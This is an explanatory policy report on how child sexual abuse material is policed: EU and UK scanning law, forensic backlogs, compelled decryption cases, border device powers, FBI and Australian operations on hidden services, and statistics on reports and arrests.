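According to press reports, the UK secretly ordered Apple in early 2025 to give it access to encrypted iCloud data, and Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption to new British customers. The order did not concern scanning, but it makes a company's promise to refuse government demands less reassuring, because even in a democracy the public may never hear of a demand.

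### European law in December 2026

EU law protects the confidentiality of private messages, so companies need a legal exception to scan them for CSAM. The first temporary exception lapsed on April 3, 2026, because the EU institutions had not agreed to extend it. Child-protection organizations said in the *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA* (Child Helpline International, 2026) that Europe was "switching its detection of child sexual abuse online off". This was an exaggeration, because the exception concerned private messages and companies could still check public posts.

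The gap lasted until July, when EU countries adopted a new exception (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 is in force until April 3, 2028. It allows scanning but does not require it, and it excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo scan voluntarily, according to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026). Alexandersson's *Chat Control 2* (2026) notes that from February 1, 2027, companies that use the exception must publish figures on their matches and errors. Those figures should make it easier to judge both sides' claims about accuracy.

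The permanent law, a regulation on child sexual abuse that the European Commission proposed in 2022, is still a draft. The Commission's proposal would let authorities order services to scan messages, including encrypted ones. The Commission argued that voluntary scanning was too patchy, since up to 95 percent of reports in 2020 had come from one company. The European Parliament said in 2023 that such orders should be a last resort and need judicial approval. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped compulsory scanning from its own position in November 2025. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes opponents who said the Council's version would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily".

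The Council and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent. Parliament wants compulsory scanning instead, but only of particular suspects. By June 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages, but a document leaked on December 1 reopened the question. Reuter reports that Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings, has proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning. The change would not force Signal to scan anyone's phone, but it might give a legal basis to a company that wanted to do so.

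The next negotiations are due on December 8. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the IWF has told the Irish government that "children's safety online is at risk" without a quick agreement. If the talks fail, the temporary exception will still apply until 2028.

### The British power over private messages

In the UK, Ofcom's codes cannot recommend scanning private communications, but section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom order an individual service to use accredited technology to find CSAM in them. Ofcom can also order a service to try to develop such technology. The section makes no exception for encryption, so an order to WhatsApp could in principle require client-side scanning.

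Ofcom must first obtain an expert's report and conclude that the order is necessary and proportionate. The technology must also meet accuracy standards that a minister has approved. In September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was technically feasible, but the government left the power in the bill. Ofcom began consulting on the accuracy standards in December 2024 and does not appear to have issued any orders under section 121.

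Section 121 also covers terrorist content, but only when people share it publicly. A short amendment could extend the section to terrorist content in private messages, and critics expect this kind of widening. Signal has said it would leave Britain rather than weaken its encryption.

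## Seizing, searching and unlocking devices

End-to-end encryption stops WhatsApp from reading a message, but the phone that sent it usually keeps a readable copy. Police who can seize and unlock that phone do not need the company's help. They normally have to examine the device even when Google or Meta has reported an account, because the report shows only what someone did with the account, and prosecutors must prove what a particular person had and knew.

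### From the warrant to the laboratory

Police in both Britain and the United States usually begin with a search warrant. An officer explains to a magistrate or judge why she expects to find illegal images at an address, often because an internet provider has linked that address to an upload. The investigation then goes roughly as follows:

1. Officers seize anything that could store the files, such as phones, laptops, games consoles and memory cards. They often do not know who in the household used the connection, so they may take everyone's devices.
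2. An examiner makes an exact copy of each disk, called an image, using equipment that prevents her own computer from changing the original. She calculates a cryptographic hash of the disk and of the copy, and if the two match she can show a court that the copy is exact. With a modern phone, she generally has to unlock it first and then extract what she can.
3. Software compares the hashes of the files with a list of known abuse images, which in Britain is the Child Abuse Image Database. This is called triage. Some forces do it at the house, so that they can leave behind devices that seem to hold nothing illegal.
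4. The examiner looks for new images, deleted files, messages, search terms and signs of who was using the device.

Triage is quick and exposes little of a person's private life, but it cannot clear a suspect, since pictures an abuser took himself will not be on the list. A full examination might find them, but it involves reading through much of the person's life and takes time away from other cases. In Computer Weekly's *The digital forensics crisis in policing*, one examiner said the hardest part of the job was knowing when to stop. An examiner might have to choose between spending six hours on a single image and opening another case with 30,000.

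Police sometimes search the homes of innocent people. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees British officials' use of surveillance powers, looked into three home searches where police found no evidence that anyone had uploaded abuse images. According to IPCO's *Annual Report 2022*, criminals had used a virtual private network, a service that routes internet traffic through another connection, so internet records led police to the wrong people. Three more reports of the problem followed in 2022. IPCO has since made guidance on spotting such cases mandatory reading. But the commissioner did not count these cases as errors by a public authority, so he had no duty to tell the families about a right to seek a remedy.

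### Months without a phone

HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, found more than 25,000 devices waiting for examination in its 2022 report, *An inspection into how well the police and other agencies use digital forensics in their investigations*, and that count was incomplete. The inspectors thought the delays in some areas were "so egregious that victims were being failed". Victims and witnesses hand over phones too, and some lost theirs for "many months", according to The Record's *British police ‘overwhelmed and ineffective’ at digital forensics, inspectorate report finds*. In early 2020, The Independent reported 12,122 devices waiting at 32 forces. A dozen forces had not answered that request for figures, so the backlog did not necessarily double between the two reports.

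More recent figures come from individual forces and vary widely. In 2025 Computer Weekly found 1,349 devices waiting in Greater Manchester. The City of London Police had 76, and none had waited more than a month. In Northern Ireland, 112 had waited over a year, and eight of those had apparently waited over two.

Devon & Cornwall Police gave a fuller breakdown of the 415 cases in its queue on 5 September 2025:

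| Time waited so far | Cases | Share of the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 month | 97 | 23% |
| 2–3 months | 112 | 27% |
| 4–6 months | 100 | 24% |
| 7–12 months | 62 | 15% |
| Over 12 months | 44 | 11% |

About a quarter had therefore waited seven months or more, and the examination had not yet started. These figures don't show how long a suspect will be without his phone, because that also depends on how long the examination takes and what the police do with the results. In Swlj23's *Looking at devices/backlog* (2026), a thread on a support forum run by the charity Stop It Now, a suspect's partner says that police seized the phone in July 2025 and received the analysis the following April, and that an officer then spent five or six weeks reviewing it. That is one family's experience, but it is consistent with the Devon and Cornwall queue.

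The United States has no inspectorate that counts devices across its thousands of police agencies, so it has no national figure comparable to the British one. Federal rules normally give officers 14 days to carry out a search, but that deadline does not apply to later examination of what they took. Courts have sometimes intervened over delays in applying for a warrant. In *United States v. Mitchell* (2009), the Eleventh Circuit threw out evidence from a hard drive because agents had seized it without a warrant and then waited 21 days to apply for one. The agent who applied had been away on a training course. The judges noted that people rely heavily on their computers at home and at work, and this is even more true of phones today.

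Police have a good reason to keep a device that holds abuse images, but a much weaker one to keep a child's tablet for a year because nobody has examined it. Copying and triaging the devices of the suspect's relatives first would spare the relatives most of the harm, but examiners would have to do that work ahead of cases in which a child may be in danger.

### British orders to disclose a key

Section 49 of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* applies when police have lawfully obtained data they cannot read, such as the contents of a locked phone. It lets them serve a notice on a person they reasonably believe has the key. The notice can require that person to supply the data in readable form or give access to it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) gives the example of handing over a phone password. The notice must be proportionate and necessary for a purpose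 such as detecting crime, and the police must have no other reasonably practicable way to get the data in readable form. They must also take advice from the National Technical Assistance Centre, a government unit that helps with encrypted material, and they normally need a judge's permission.

Under section 53, knowingly refusing is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. Five years is also the maximum for possessing an indecent photograph, so refusing mainly helps suspects whose disks would prove a more serious crime, such as distributing images or raping a child. In 2010 a court in Lancashire sentenced Oliver Drage, a 19-year-old suspect in a child exploitation inquiry, to 16 weeks for withholding a 50-character password. Nobody could say whether he had avoided a longer sentence by refusing or had little incriminating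 material on his computer.

Public data on how often this happens is poor. The Chief Surveillance Commissioner, who then oversaw the power, reported that police served 15 notices in the year to March 2009. Eleven people failed to comply; prosecutors had charged seven of them and courts had convicted two. IPCO counted 108 applications to the technical centre in 2017 and reported that the centre declined two, but IPCO did not publish how many people refused to comply or were convicted. Its inspectors typically saw notices for phones seized in drug and child exploitation cases, and found the notices justified overall.

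IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) breaks down 363,656 warrants and authorisations by type, but its statistics include no total for section 49 notices. Every authority has to keep a central record of its notices and whether people complied, so IPCO could presumably publish these numbers. Without them, it is hard to tell whether the threat of prison gets people to unlock their devices or mostly leads to punishment for those who don't.

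The main objection is that the law makes a suspect help to convict himself. The Court of Appeal considered this in *R v S and A* (2008), which arose from a terrorism investigation involving two men with encrypted computers. The court said that an encryption key, like the key to a locked drawer, exists whatever the suspect wants. It accepted that a suspect's knowledge of the key might incriminate him, for example by showing that the computer was his, but said the trial judge could exclude evidence of that knowledge if using it would be unfair.

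A suspect may also have forgotten the password. If prosecutors prove that he once had it, the court presumes that he still does. Once he produces enough evidence to raise the issue, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he still has it. The rule is fair in principle, but evidence of forgetting is difficult to produce.

### The American privilege against self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution provides that nobody can be compelled to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. This protects people from having to communicate what they know, but it does not protect documents they wrote voluntarily or stop police from taking their blood or fingerprints.

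Handing over documents can communicate something too. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), a case about tax papers, the Supreme Court said that a person who complies with a demand for papers in effect admits that they exist, that he has them, and that they are the ones the government asked for. But if the government already knows all this, his admission adds little and the court can compel him to hand over the papers. Lawyers call this the "foregone conclusion" exception.

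In December 2006, Sebastien Boucher drove from Canada into Vermont, and a border agent asked him to show where he kept his downloads. He pointed the agent to drive Z on his laptop, where the agent saw what appeared to be CSAM. Agents arrested him and shut down the laptop, then could not reopen the drive because it was encrypted. A grand jury, which investigates serious federal crimes, demanded an unencrypted copy of the drive.

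Producing an unencrypted copy of the drive would show that the files existed and that Boucher had access to the drive, but he had already led the agent to it, and the agent had seen some of the files. It might also help prove that the files were his, so the government promised not to use the act of decryption as evidence of that. In 2009 a federal judge ordered him to comply. The result would probably have been different if the agents had found only a locked drive. In 2012 the Eleventh Circuit ruled for a man in roughly that position, because the government could not show that there were any files on his encrypted drives or that he could open them.

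Courts have since disagreed about what the government must already know. In *Commonwealth v. Jones* (2019), a sex-trafficking case, the highest court in Massachusetts held that prosecutors need only prove beyond reasonable doubt that the suspect knows the password. New Jersey's Supreme Court took a similar approach in *State v. Andrews* (2020), where it ordered a sheriff's officer, accused of helping a drug suspect, to disclose the passcodes to two phones.

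Pennsylvania's Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Commonwealth v. Davis* (2019), holding that the exception does not apply to passwords at all, since disclosing a password reveals the contents of a person's mind. Joseph Davis, a suspect in a CSAM case, had told agents that his password was 64 characters long and that giving it to them would only hurt him. In *Seo v. State* (2020), Indiana's Supreme Court let a woman accused of harassment keep her phone locked because the state could not say which files it expected to find. The US Supreme Court declined to review the Pennsylvania and New Jersey decisions. In 2023 Illinois sided with Massachusetts and New Jersey, while Utah's highest court held that the exception does not apply when police ask a suspect to tell them his code.

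The argument for the Massachusetts rule is that a judge has already authorised a search of the phone, and by unlocking it the suspect reveals only that he can. But nearly everyone can unlock their own phone, so under this rule the privilege would hardly ever protect a phone's owner, however little the police knew about what was on it. The Indiana rule requires police to know something about the phone's contents first. It would not block every CSAM investigation, because a hash match on an upload identifies a particular file, but police might still have to show that the file was on the device they wanted to open.

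The Third Circuit's *United States v. Apple MacPro Computer* (2017) shows how strong such evidence can be and how harsh the American penalty for refusal can be. Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police sergeant, said he could not remember the passwords to two encrypted hard drives. Examiners had unlocked the computer attached to the drives and found records of thousands of downloaded files whose hashes matched known CSAM. The files themselves were on the locked drives. His sister also told investigators that he had shown her abuse images stored on the drives.

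A judge jailed Rawls for contempt of court in September 2015, to hold him until he complied. The Third Circuit upheld the order in 2017. It checked only for obvious error, because he had not properly raised his Fifth Amendment argument earlier, and found none. In a footnote it suggested that the government needed to know only that he could decrypt the drives. In February 2020 the same court ordered his release, ruling that a federal statute limits this kind of confinement to 18 months. By then he had spent more than four years in jail, and prosecutors had not charged him over the images.

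The evidence against Rawls leaves little doubt about what was on the drives. But he was in jail for almost as long as the maximum British sentence for refusing, without a jury deciding whether he had forgotten the passwords. The British approach, with a trial and a fixed sentence, seems clearly better on this point.

### Fingerprints and faces

Many people unlock their phones with a finger or their face, which seems to reveal nothing in their minds. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in *United States v. Payne* (2024), where California police had used the thumb of Jeremy Payne, a parolee, to unlock his phone. The court compared this to taking fingerprints at a police station, because it required no thought from him.

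In *United States v. Brown* (2025), the federal appeals court for Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result for Peter Schwartz, a January 6 Capitol riot defendant. FBI agents had made him unlock his phone with his thumb. The court held that by doing so he had communicated that he knew how to open the phone and had control over it.

The two cases differ slightly. Payne's judges treated the officers as using his thumb themselves, while Schwartz responded to an order to unlock the phone. If that difference matters, an officer who grabs a suspect's hand is on safer legal ground than one who tells him to unlock the phone, which would give officers an odd incentive to use force. Either way, the investigator gets everything on the phone and good evidence of whose it is.

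### Opening phones at the British border

British police and border officers have stronger powers over travellers. Under Schedule 7 to the Terrorism Act 2000, an officer at a port or airport can question someone, without grounds for suspicion, to find out whether he appears to be involved in terrorism. The officer can detain him for up to six hours, search his phone and copy what is on it. A traveller who wilfully withholds a password faces up to three months in prison.

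In November 2016 officers at Heathrow stopped Muhammad Rabbani, the director of the campaign group CAGE. He refused to give his passwords, saying he was protecting confidential material about a man who alleged torture. A court convicted him the following year and gave him a conditional discharge, meaning no punishment unless he reoffended. In April 2023 police stopped Ernest Moret, a French publisher on his way to the London Book Fair, and asked him about protests in France. They arrested him when he would not unlock his devices. Jonathan Hall, then the reviewer of terrorism law, concluded that the police should not have used the power on him.

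The case for Schedule 7 is that officers have only a short time with a traveller and may not know enough to suspect him. The drawback, which Moret's treatment illustrates, is that when officers need no suspicion, it is difficult to show at the time that they have stopped someone for the wrong reason. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2019 that an earlier version of the power lacked adequate safeguards for private life. Parliament had tightened the power by then, but still did not require officers to suspect the people they stopped.

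The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, created a narrower power for abuse images. Before the Act, customs officers could make travellers hand over a device but could not make them unlock it.

| Power | Grounds | Prior approval by a judge | If the person refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 49 notice | Reasonable belief that the person has the key, and no other practicable way in | Normally | Up to 2 years in prison, or 5 in national-security and child-indecency cases |
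| Schedule 7 | No suspicion needed | No | Up to 3 months in prison |
| 2026 border power | Reasonable grounds to suspect that the device stores child sexual abuse images | No | Arrest for obstruction, and seizure of the device for a full download |

According to the Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the scan takes about 15 seconds and looks only for images in the national database. It copies nothing, and the officer sees an alert rather than the picture. If it works as described, the scan intrudes far less on an innocent traveller than a search of her messages would. A traveller who refuses on principle exposes much more, because the full download may reveal other offences. This design gives people a strong reason to agree to the scan, whether or not the officer's suspicion was sound.

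The Home Office asked travellers to let officers test the scanner on their devices. Over 80 percent agreed, and officers examined 44 devices. The Home Office reports that 70 percent of these produced "actionable intelligence", of which 33 percent was relevant to child protection. That is about 31 devices, perhaps ten of which produced intelligence of this kind.

These numbers are small, and the factsheet does not explain how officers chose the travellers. If they picked people whom the police already suspected, a high success rate would be weak evidence of how the power will work when ordinary officers use it. The factsheet also does not define actionable intelligence, count the false alarms, or give the number of arrests and convictions that followed. Because the trial relied on consent, it cannot show what was on the phones of people who refused, and the new power is meant for those people.

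Two-thirds of the intelligence from the trials apparently had nothing to do with protecting children, although a scanner that recognises only known abuse images should not produce intelligence about anything else. The most likely explanation is that officers learned things by talking to the travellers or looking further into their devices, in which case the 70 percent figure does not measure the 15-second scan.

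The statute also does not limit scans to known images. Section 84 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets an officer scan a device with any technology the minister has approved for finding abuse images, which in England, Wales and Northern Ireland include prohibited drawings. Because the section has no such limit, a future minister could, without a new Act, approve a classifier that looks for new images and raises many more false alarms.

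The requirement of reasonable suspicion is a safeguard compared with Schedule 7, but it protects the person whose device police want to search only if the suspicion has to be about her. Under another recent power, the suspicion can be about what the device contains. Home Office guidance, *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025 seizure of electronic devices*, explains that officers can take a device from someone arriving by small boat or hidden in a lorry if they reasonably suspect that it contains information about certain immigration offences. The owner "could be a non-suspect", such as a passenger whose phone holds messages from the smuggler.

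## Police hacking and infiltration of hidden services

Police need a suspect's home address before they can search the home for devices. If the suspect visited an ordinary website, police can usually get the visitor's IP address from the site's log and trace it with a subpoena, as an investigator did in the Lowers case.

A hidden service is a website that people can reach only through an anonymity network such as Tor. Tor passes each request through a series of computers run by volunteers around the world, which hides both the site's location and its visitors' locations. Police therefore don't know which hosting company to approach, and if they do find the server, they can't use its log to trace visitors to their homes.

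Using Tor is not suspicious in itself. The US Navy developed it to protect government communications, and *United States v. Taylor* (Newsom, 2019) lists police officers, journalists and people researching embarrassing topics among its lawful users.

Police have three main ways of identifying the people who use a hidden service, and they often combine them. They can find the person who runs the site and take it over. They can send code to visitors' computers that makes the computers send identifying information back to police, which the FBI calls a network investigative technique (NIT). They can also join the site undercover, sometimes through the account of a member they have arrested, and gather clues from what people post.

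### Playpen

The FBI used the first two methods against Playpen, a site for sharing CSAM that Steven Chase of Naples, Florida, set up in August 2014. It soon had more than 150,000 members. Chase accidentally exposed the site's real IP address that December, according to Law&Crime, and a foreign police force noticed and told the FBI. Agents arrested Chase on February 19, 2015. The FBI moved Playpen to a government server in Virginia and ran it for 13 days instead of closing it.

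A magistrate judge in Virginia approved the NIT on February 20. When someone logged in and downloaded material from the site, the NIT's code came with it and made that person's computer send the FBI seven pieces of information, including its real IP address and the name its owner had given it. One computer was called "RyansComputer". The FBI subpoenaed its internet provider, learned that the subscriber was James Ryan Taylor of Birmingham, Alabama, and obtained a second warrant to search his home.

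The warrant covered anyone who logged in, but Motherboard reports that the FBI used the code on people who visited certain threads. It collected more than 8,000 IP addresses in 120 countries, of which a little over 1,000 appeared to belong to people in the United States.

By May 2017 the operation had led to the arrest of at least 350 people in the United States and 520 abroad, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Man Sentenced to Prison for Engaging in a Child Exploitation Enterprise*. American prosecutors had charged 25 producers of abuse images and 51 alleged hands-on abusers. Police had identified or rescued 55 American children and at least 186 in other countries. Marco News' *Golden Gate Estates man accused of running child porn website* (2017) puts the number of children abroad at 296. Chase received 30 years in prison, and two men who helped him run the site received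 20 years each.

That is roughly one arrest for every nine IP addresses. Police may have arrested a larger share of users, because one person can connect from several addresses.

### A warrant for computers anywhere

In 2015, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure generally allowed a magistrate judge to issue warrants only for property in her own district. The Playpen server was in Virginia, but the computers the FBI wanted to search could be anywhere, and the FBI couldn't know where until it had searched them.

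The government later argued that the NIT was a "tracking device", which a magistrate may authorise for use outside her district if officers install it within it. Newsom rejected this argument, reasoning that a GPS tracker on a car shows where the car is but not who owns it, whereas the NIT sent identifying details and no location. He held that the warrant was void from the start, so the FBI had in effect searched Taylor's computer without a warrant and violated the Fourth Amendment.

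Taylor still lost. American courts exclude illegally obtained evidence to deter police misconduct, so they generally admit it if officers reasonably relied on a warrant that turned out to be invalid. Newsom held that this "good faith" exception applies even to a void warrant, because the magistrate made the mistake. Ten other federal appeals courts had already refused to exclude evidence from the Playpen warrant. Trial judges had excluded the evidence in at least four cases by November 2016, but the appeals courts reversed such rulings when the government challenged them.

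Judge Gerald Tjoflat dissented from this part of the decision in Taylor's case. He pointed out that the FBI said in its application that the property to be searched was in the Eastern District of Virginia. The words "wherever located" appeared only on page 29 of a 31-page affidavit. In 2013 a magistrate in Texas had refused a similar warrant because the FBI did not know where the target computer was. The Justice Department then asked for a change to Rule 41. About two months before the Playpen application, it gave the pursuit of child pornography groups on Tor as an example of why it needed the change.

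Newsom answered that officers must give a judge the facts but need not warn her of possible legal problems. That standard is fair for an ordinary detective, but less convincing for a team that included federal prosecutors, whose department had been telling the courts for over a year that the rule did not fit this kind of search. Torruella (2017), in *United States v. Levin*, excused the FBI partly because there was "no precedent on point", which overlooks the Texas decision.

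Privacy groups objected more broadly that one warrant should not cover so many people. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) calculated that the warrant allowed the FBI to search up to 158,000 computers. Levin, the defendant in Torruella's case, compared it to a general warrant, which lets officers decide whom to search. Torruella replied that this warrant named a specific group, the people who logged in to Playpen with a username and password. The site's front page showed sexualised pictures of young girls, and a person had to install the software and find the address to reach it. This is a good answer for Playpen, but it would be weaker for a site that also hosted a lot of lawful material, because logging in would be weaker evidence of what a visitor wanted.

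### Secret flaws and the new rule

Some defendants escaped conviction because the FBI would not explain how its code worked. Jay Michaud, a teacher in Washington state, said he could not defend himself without knowing which weakness in his software the FBI had exploited. The judge agreed, and excluded the evidence when the government refused to disclose it. KSL's *Child porn case dropped as US refuses to show software code* reports that prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2017. Farivar (2017), in *To keep Tor hack source code secret, DOJ dismisses child porn case*, reports that this was only the second such dismissal among nearly 200 Playpen cases.

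By then the government had the rule it wanted, which took effect on December 1, 2016. It lets a magistrate in any district where activities related to a crime may have occurred authorise a remote search if someone has used technology to conceal the computer's location. The Justice Department said the rule only settled which judge to ask, and that officers still had to show probable cause. According to JD Supra, critics replied that it could allow surveillance without geographic limits and affect anyone who uses ordinary privacy tools.

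The department was right that some judge has to be able to hear these applications. Otherwise, hiding a computer's location would put it beyond the reach of any warrant. But an American procedural rule can't settle whether the FBI may search a computer in Greece, and most of the addresses the bureau collected from Playpen were foreign. A lawyer at Privacy International, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Playpen*, warned that other countries might claim the same right to hack devices in the United States. The new rule is also not limited to child abuse, so a magistrate could use it to authorise hacking people who visit a hidden service for drugs or any kind of contraband file.

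### Childs Play, Kidflix and a Norwegian operation

In October 2016 police in Queensland, Australia, took over Childs Play, an abuse forum with more than a million profiles, after the arrest of two men in Virginia gave investigators access. Officers posed as the site's founders for 11 months. DW's *Norway paper* (2017) reports that an expert working for the Norwegian newspaper VG discovered in January 2017 that the police were hosting the site. VG published the story that October, after the site had closed.

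Police chose Australia partly for legal reasons. Techdirt's *Australian Police Ran A Dark Web Child Porn Site For Eleven Months* (2017) reports that the site's servers had been in Europe, and that both the Australians and their European partners saw advantages in moving it to a country that gives police unusually broad powers. IBTimes UK's *Operation Artemis* credits the operation with 1,000 arrests in its headline, but that number is much less certain than the Playpen figures, which come with a breakdown from the Justice Department.

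In Europol's operation against Kidflix, a site where people paid to stream abuse videos, investigators instead analysed payments to identify suspects. They had identified 1,393 by March 2025, and police had arrested 79 of them, The Hacker News (2025) reports. Police also seized more than 3,000 devices, according to CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain. Europol counted 1.8 million users who logged on between April 2022 and March 2025, when German and Dutch authorities seized a server holding about 72,000 videos.

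Police identified about one user in 1,300 and had arrested about one in 23,000, based on those numbers. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because some people will have used several accounts and the investigation was continuing. Even so, the operation that Europol called its largest against child sexual exploitation left nearly all the site's users unidentified. Some of those identified were suspected of abusing children themselves, and DW reports that investigators identified a "serial" abuser in the United States.

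In July 2026, police announced 28 arrests in seven countries after again tracing payments. The suspects, all men, had allegedly bought access to forums on hidden services with Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to be hard to trace. Kripos, Norway's national criminal investigation service, led the operation and had developed its own method of tracing Monero, according to NRK's *Kripos* (2026). Swissinfo's *Police, including in Switzerland, arrest 28 in child abuse operation* (2026) reports that police rescued three children and expected to make more arrests.

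Small groups can take just as long to investigate. In March 2026 an Australian court sentenced a 78-year-old man to six and a half years in prison for offences that included running an invite-only site where members shared abuse material. The investigation had begun in June 2022, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Melbourne man jailed for grooming children on the darknet* (2026).

### Whether police may run these sites

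The FBI defended keeping Playpen open by saying it had no other way to catch the people posting and downloading the images. If it had closed the site on the day it arrested Chase, it would have had many usernames but few real names, and the members could have moved to other sites. The blog emptywheel asked why the FBI could not have hacked the site while it was still on a commercial server in North Carolina. Perhaps it could have, but the site would still have been open to its members in the meantime. Following payments is a better alternative because police don't have to distribute anything, though it only works on sites that charge.

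The operation also found 51 people who were allegedly abusing children themselves, about one in seven of the Americans arrested. Police might eventually have caught some of them by other means, but a delay of a year or two matters a great deal to a child who is being abused.

The FBI probably did considerable harm by running the site. During those 13 days, the site held more than 23,000 images and videos, and users could download over 9,000 of them directly from the FBI, according to court filings described by TheBlaze (2016). Nobody can recall any copies that users downloaded, and by the reasoning in the case of the journalist Larry Matthews, those copies harm the children whatever the FBI's motives were.

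Many members would have found the same images on another site, so the number of downloads overstates the extra harm. Running a site for 13 days seems justifiable for the sake of more than 200 children. The case for 11 months is weaker, because the harm builds up and new users may join. The Queensland police would need to show that they kept finding children at a rate that made up for that harm.

Police go further when they post an abuse image than when they leave existing ones in place. The administrator of Childs Play had promised to post a monthly message containing an abuse image. Members assumed that police could not lawfully do this, so a missing message would warn them that he had lost control of the site. The Australian officers posted the image. The mother of a girl whose pictures were on the site told VG that the police should not use her daughter as bait.

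Her objection is strong. The girl gained nothing from the operation, and officers chose to circulate a picture of abuse to help other children. The defence is that a missed message would have scattered the members and lost the chance to identify them. But this kind of test is useful only while criminals believe that police will not pass it. Once they know otherwise, they can demand something worse, such as new material, which no police force could supply. In 2020 Germany partly addressed the problem by allowing investigators, with a court's consent, to post computer-generated abuse images not based on any real child. This spares real victims, but it too may stop working as forums adapt.

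Courts have done little to resolve these questions. Emptywheel links to a report that a judge found the FBI's 13 days were not "outrageous conduct", the standard for dismissing a case because of what the government did. That standard protects defendants, so it is poorly suited to weighing the interests of the children in the images. A judge could weigh those interests better before an operation begins, by setting a time limit and requiring police to show how many children they expect to reach.

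Technologists object most to the secrecy about software flaws. The Tor browser is based on Firefox, and a flaw that lets the FBI into a suspect's computer may also let a criminal or a foreign government into a journalist's. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, unsuccessfully asked the judge in Michaud's case to have the government tell it about the flaw before telling the defence. The FBI kept the flaw secret because it couldn't use it against another site once it was repaired. But the secrecy led to the loss of at least one prosecution and put people who had nothing to do with Playpen at risk. Telling the developer privately as soon as an operation ends would protect these people, and the police would keep the evidence they had already collected.

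## How much enforcement achieves, and with what police capacity

The Kidflix operation closed a large abuse site but identified fewer than one in a thousand of its users. Whether that counts as success depends on the aim of enforcement. A ban on possessing abuse images has four main aims, each with its own measures of progress.

| Aim | Main measure | Main weakness of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Remove files | Takedown notices, and how quickly companies act on them | Nobody can count the copies on private devices |
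| Catch offenders | Arrests, charges and convictions | Police can raise the numbers by choosing easy cases |
| Safeguard children | Children whom police record as rescued or safeguarded | The terms cover very different levels of danger |
| Deter others | Experiments with warning messages | Someone who turns back may look elsewhere |

### Removing files

NCMEC sent online companies more than 172,000 notices in 2025 about images or text on their services. Images and videos came down in 2.6 days on average, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, but other people usually have copies and upload them again. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in reports to NCMEC over 20 years.

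Only about half of the 29.4 million images and 28 percent of the 26.3 million videos that companies reported in 2025 were unique, so much of the work is finding the same files again. Hash lists make this easier, but only 78 companies were using NCMEC's list at the end of the year.

### Why the number of reports rises and falls

People often cite the total number of CyberTipline reports as a measure of the problem. It fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, then rose to 21.3 million in 2025. NCMEC publishes each year's total the following spring, so there is no figure for 2026 yet.

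NCMEC (2025) attributes part of the fall to "bundling", which lets a large company combine its reports about one viral image or video. Thorn's *What the 2024 NCMEC CyberTipline Report Says About Child Safety* gives the 2024 total as 29.2 million incidents when each is counted separately. Bundling therefore explains a little over half of the fall. The NZ Herald reports that NCMEC told a US Senate committee the "likeliest factor" in the rest was Facebook's introduction of end-to-end encryption from December 2023. If so, millions of incidents dropped out of the figures because Facebook could no longer detect them.

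The rise in 2025 is even less informative. About 1.1 million of that year's reports came from Amazon AI Services, which had been checking data for training AI models. Amazon later had people review them and found that 99.6 percent were false positives, leaving 4,376 confirmed cases, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total would have been about 20.2 million, slightly lower than in 2024. Reports of abuse images probably fell, given that reports of adults enticing children online more than doubled, to 1.4 million, partly because the REPORT Act had made them compulsory.

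Amazon's reports also distort the figures on AI. NCMEC linked 1.5 million reports in 2025 to generative AI. Of those that did not come from Amazon, more than 145,000 concerned people using AI tools to alter abuse files, and about 7,000 concerned people generating or possessing AI-made abuse images, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Another 133,000 contained too little information to show how anyone had used AI. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that companies tick the form's "Generative AI" box for different reasons.

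The IWF's figures are more reliable because its analysts assess the images. They found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*).

### From reports to arrests

Most CyberTipline reports concern people outside the United States. Most of those that NCMEC can trace to an American state go to 61 Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, which are networks of federal, state and local agencies. OJJDP, the Justice Department office that funds the task forces, publishes national totals for investigations and arrests on its page *Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force Program*. The radio station WIBC reports fuller figures for Indiana.

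| | Reports received | Investigations | Arrests | Children rescued or safeguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US task forces | 908,762 (2023) | About 203,000 (fiscal year 2024) | Over 12,600 (fiscal year 2024) | – |
| Indiana, 2025 | 29,635 | 3,164 | Nearly 500 | Over 120 |
| UK | Over 92,000 (2025) | – | About 12,000 a year | About 14,400 a year |

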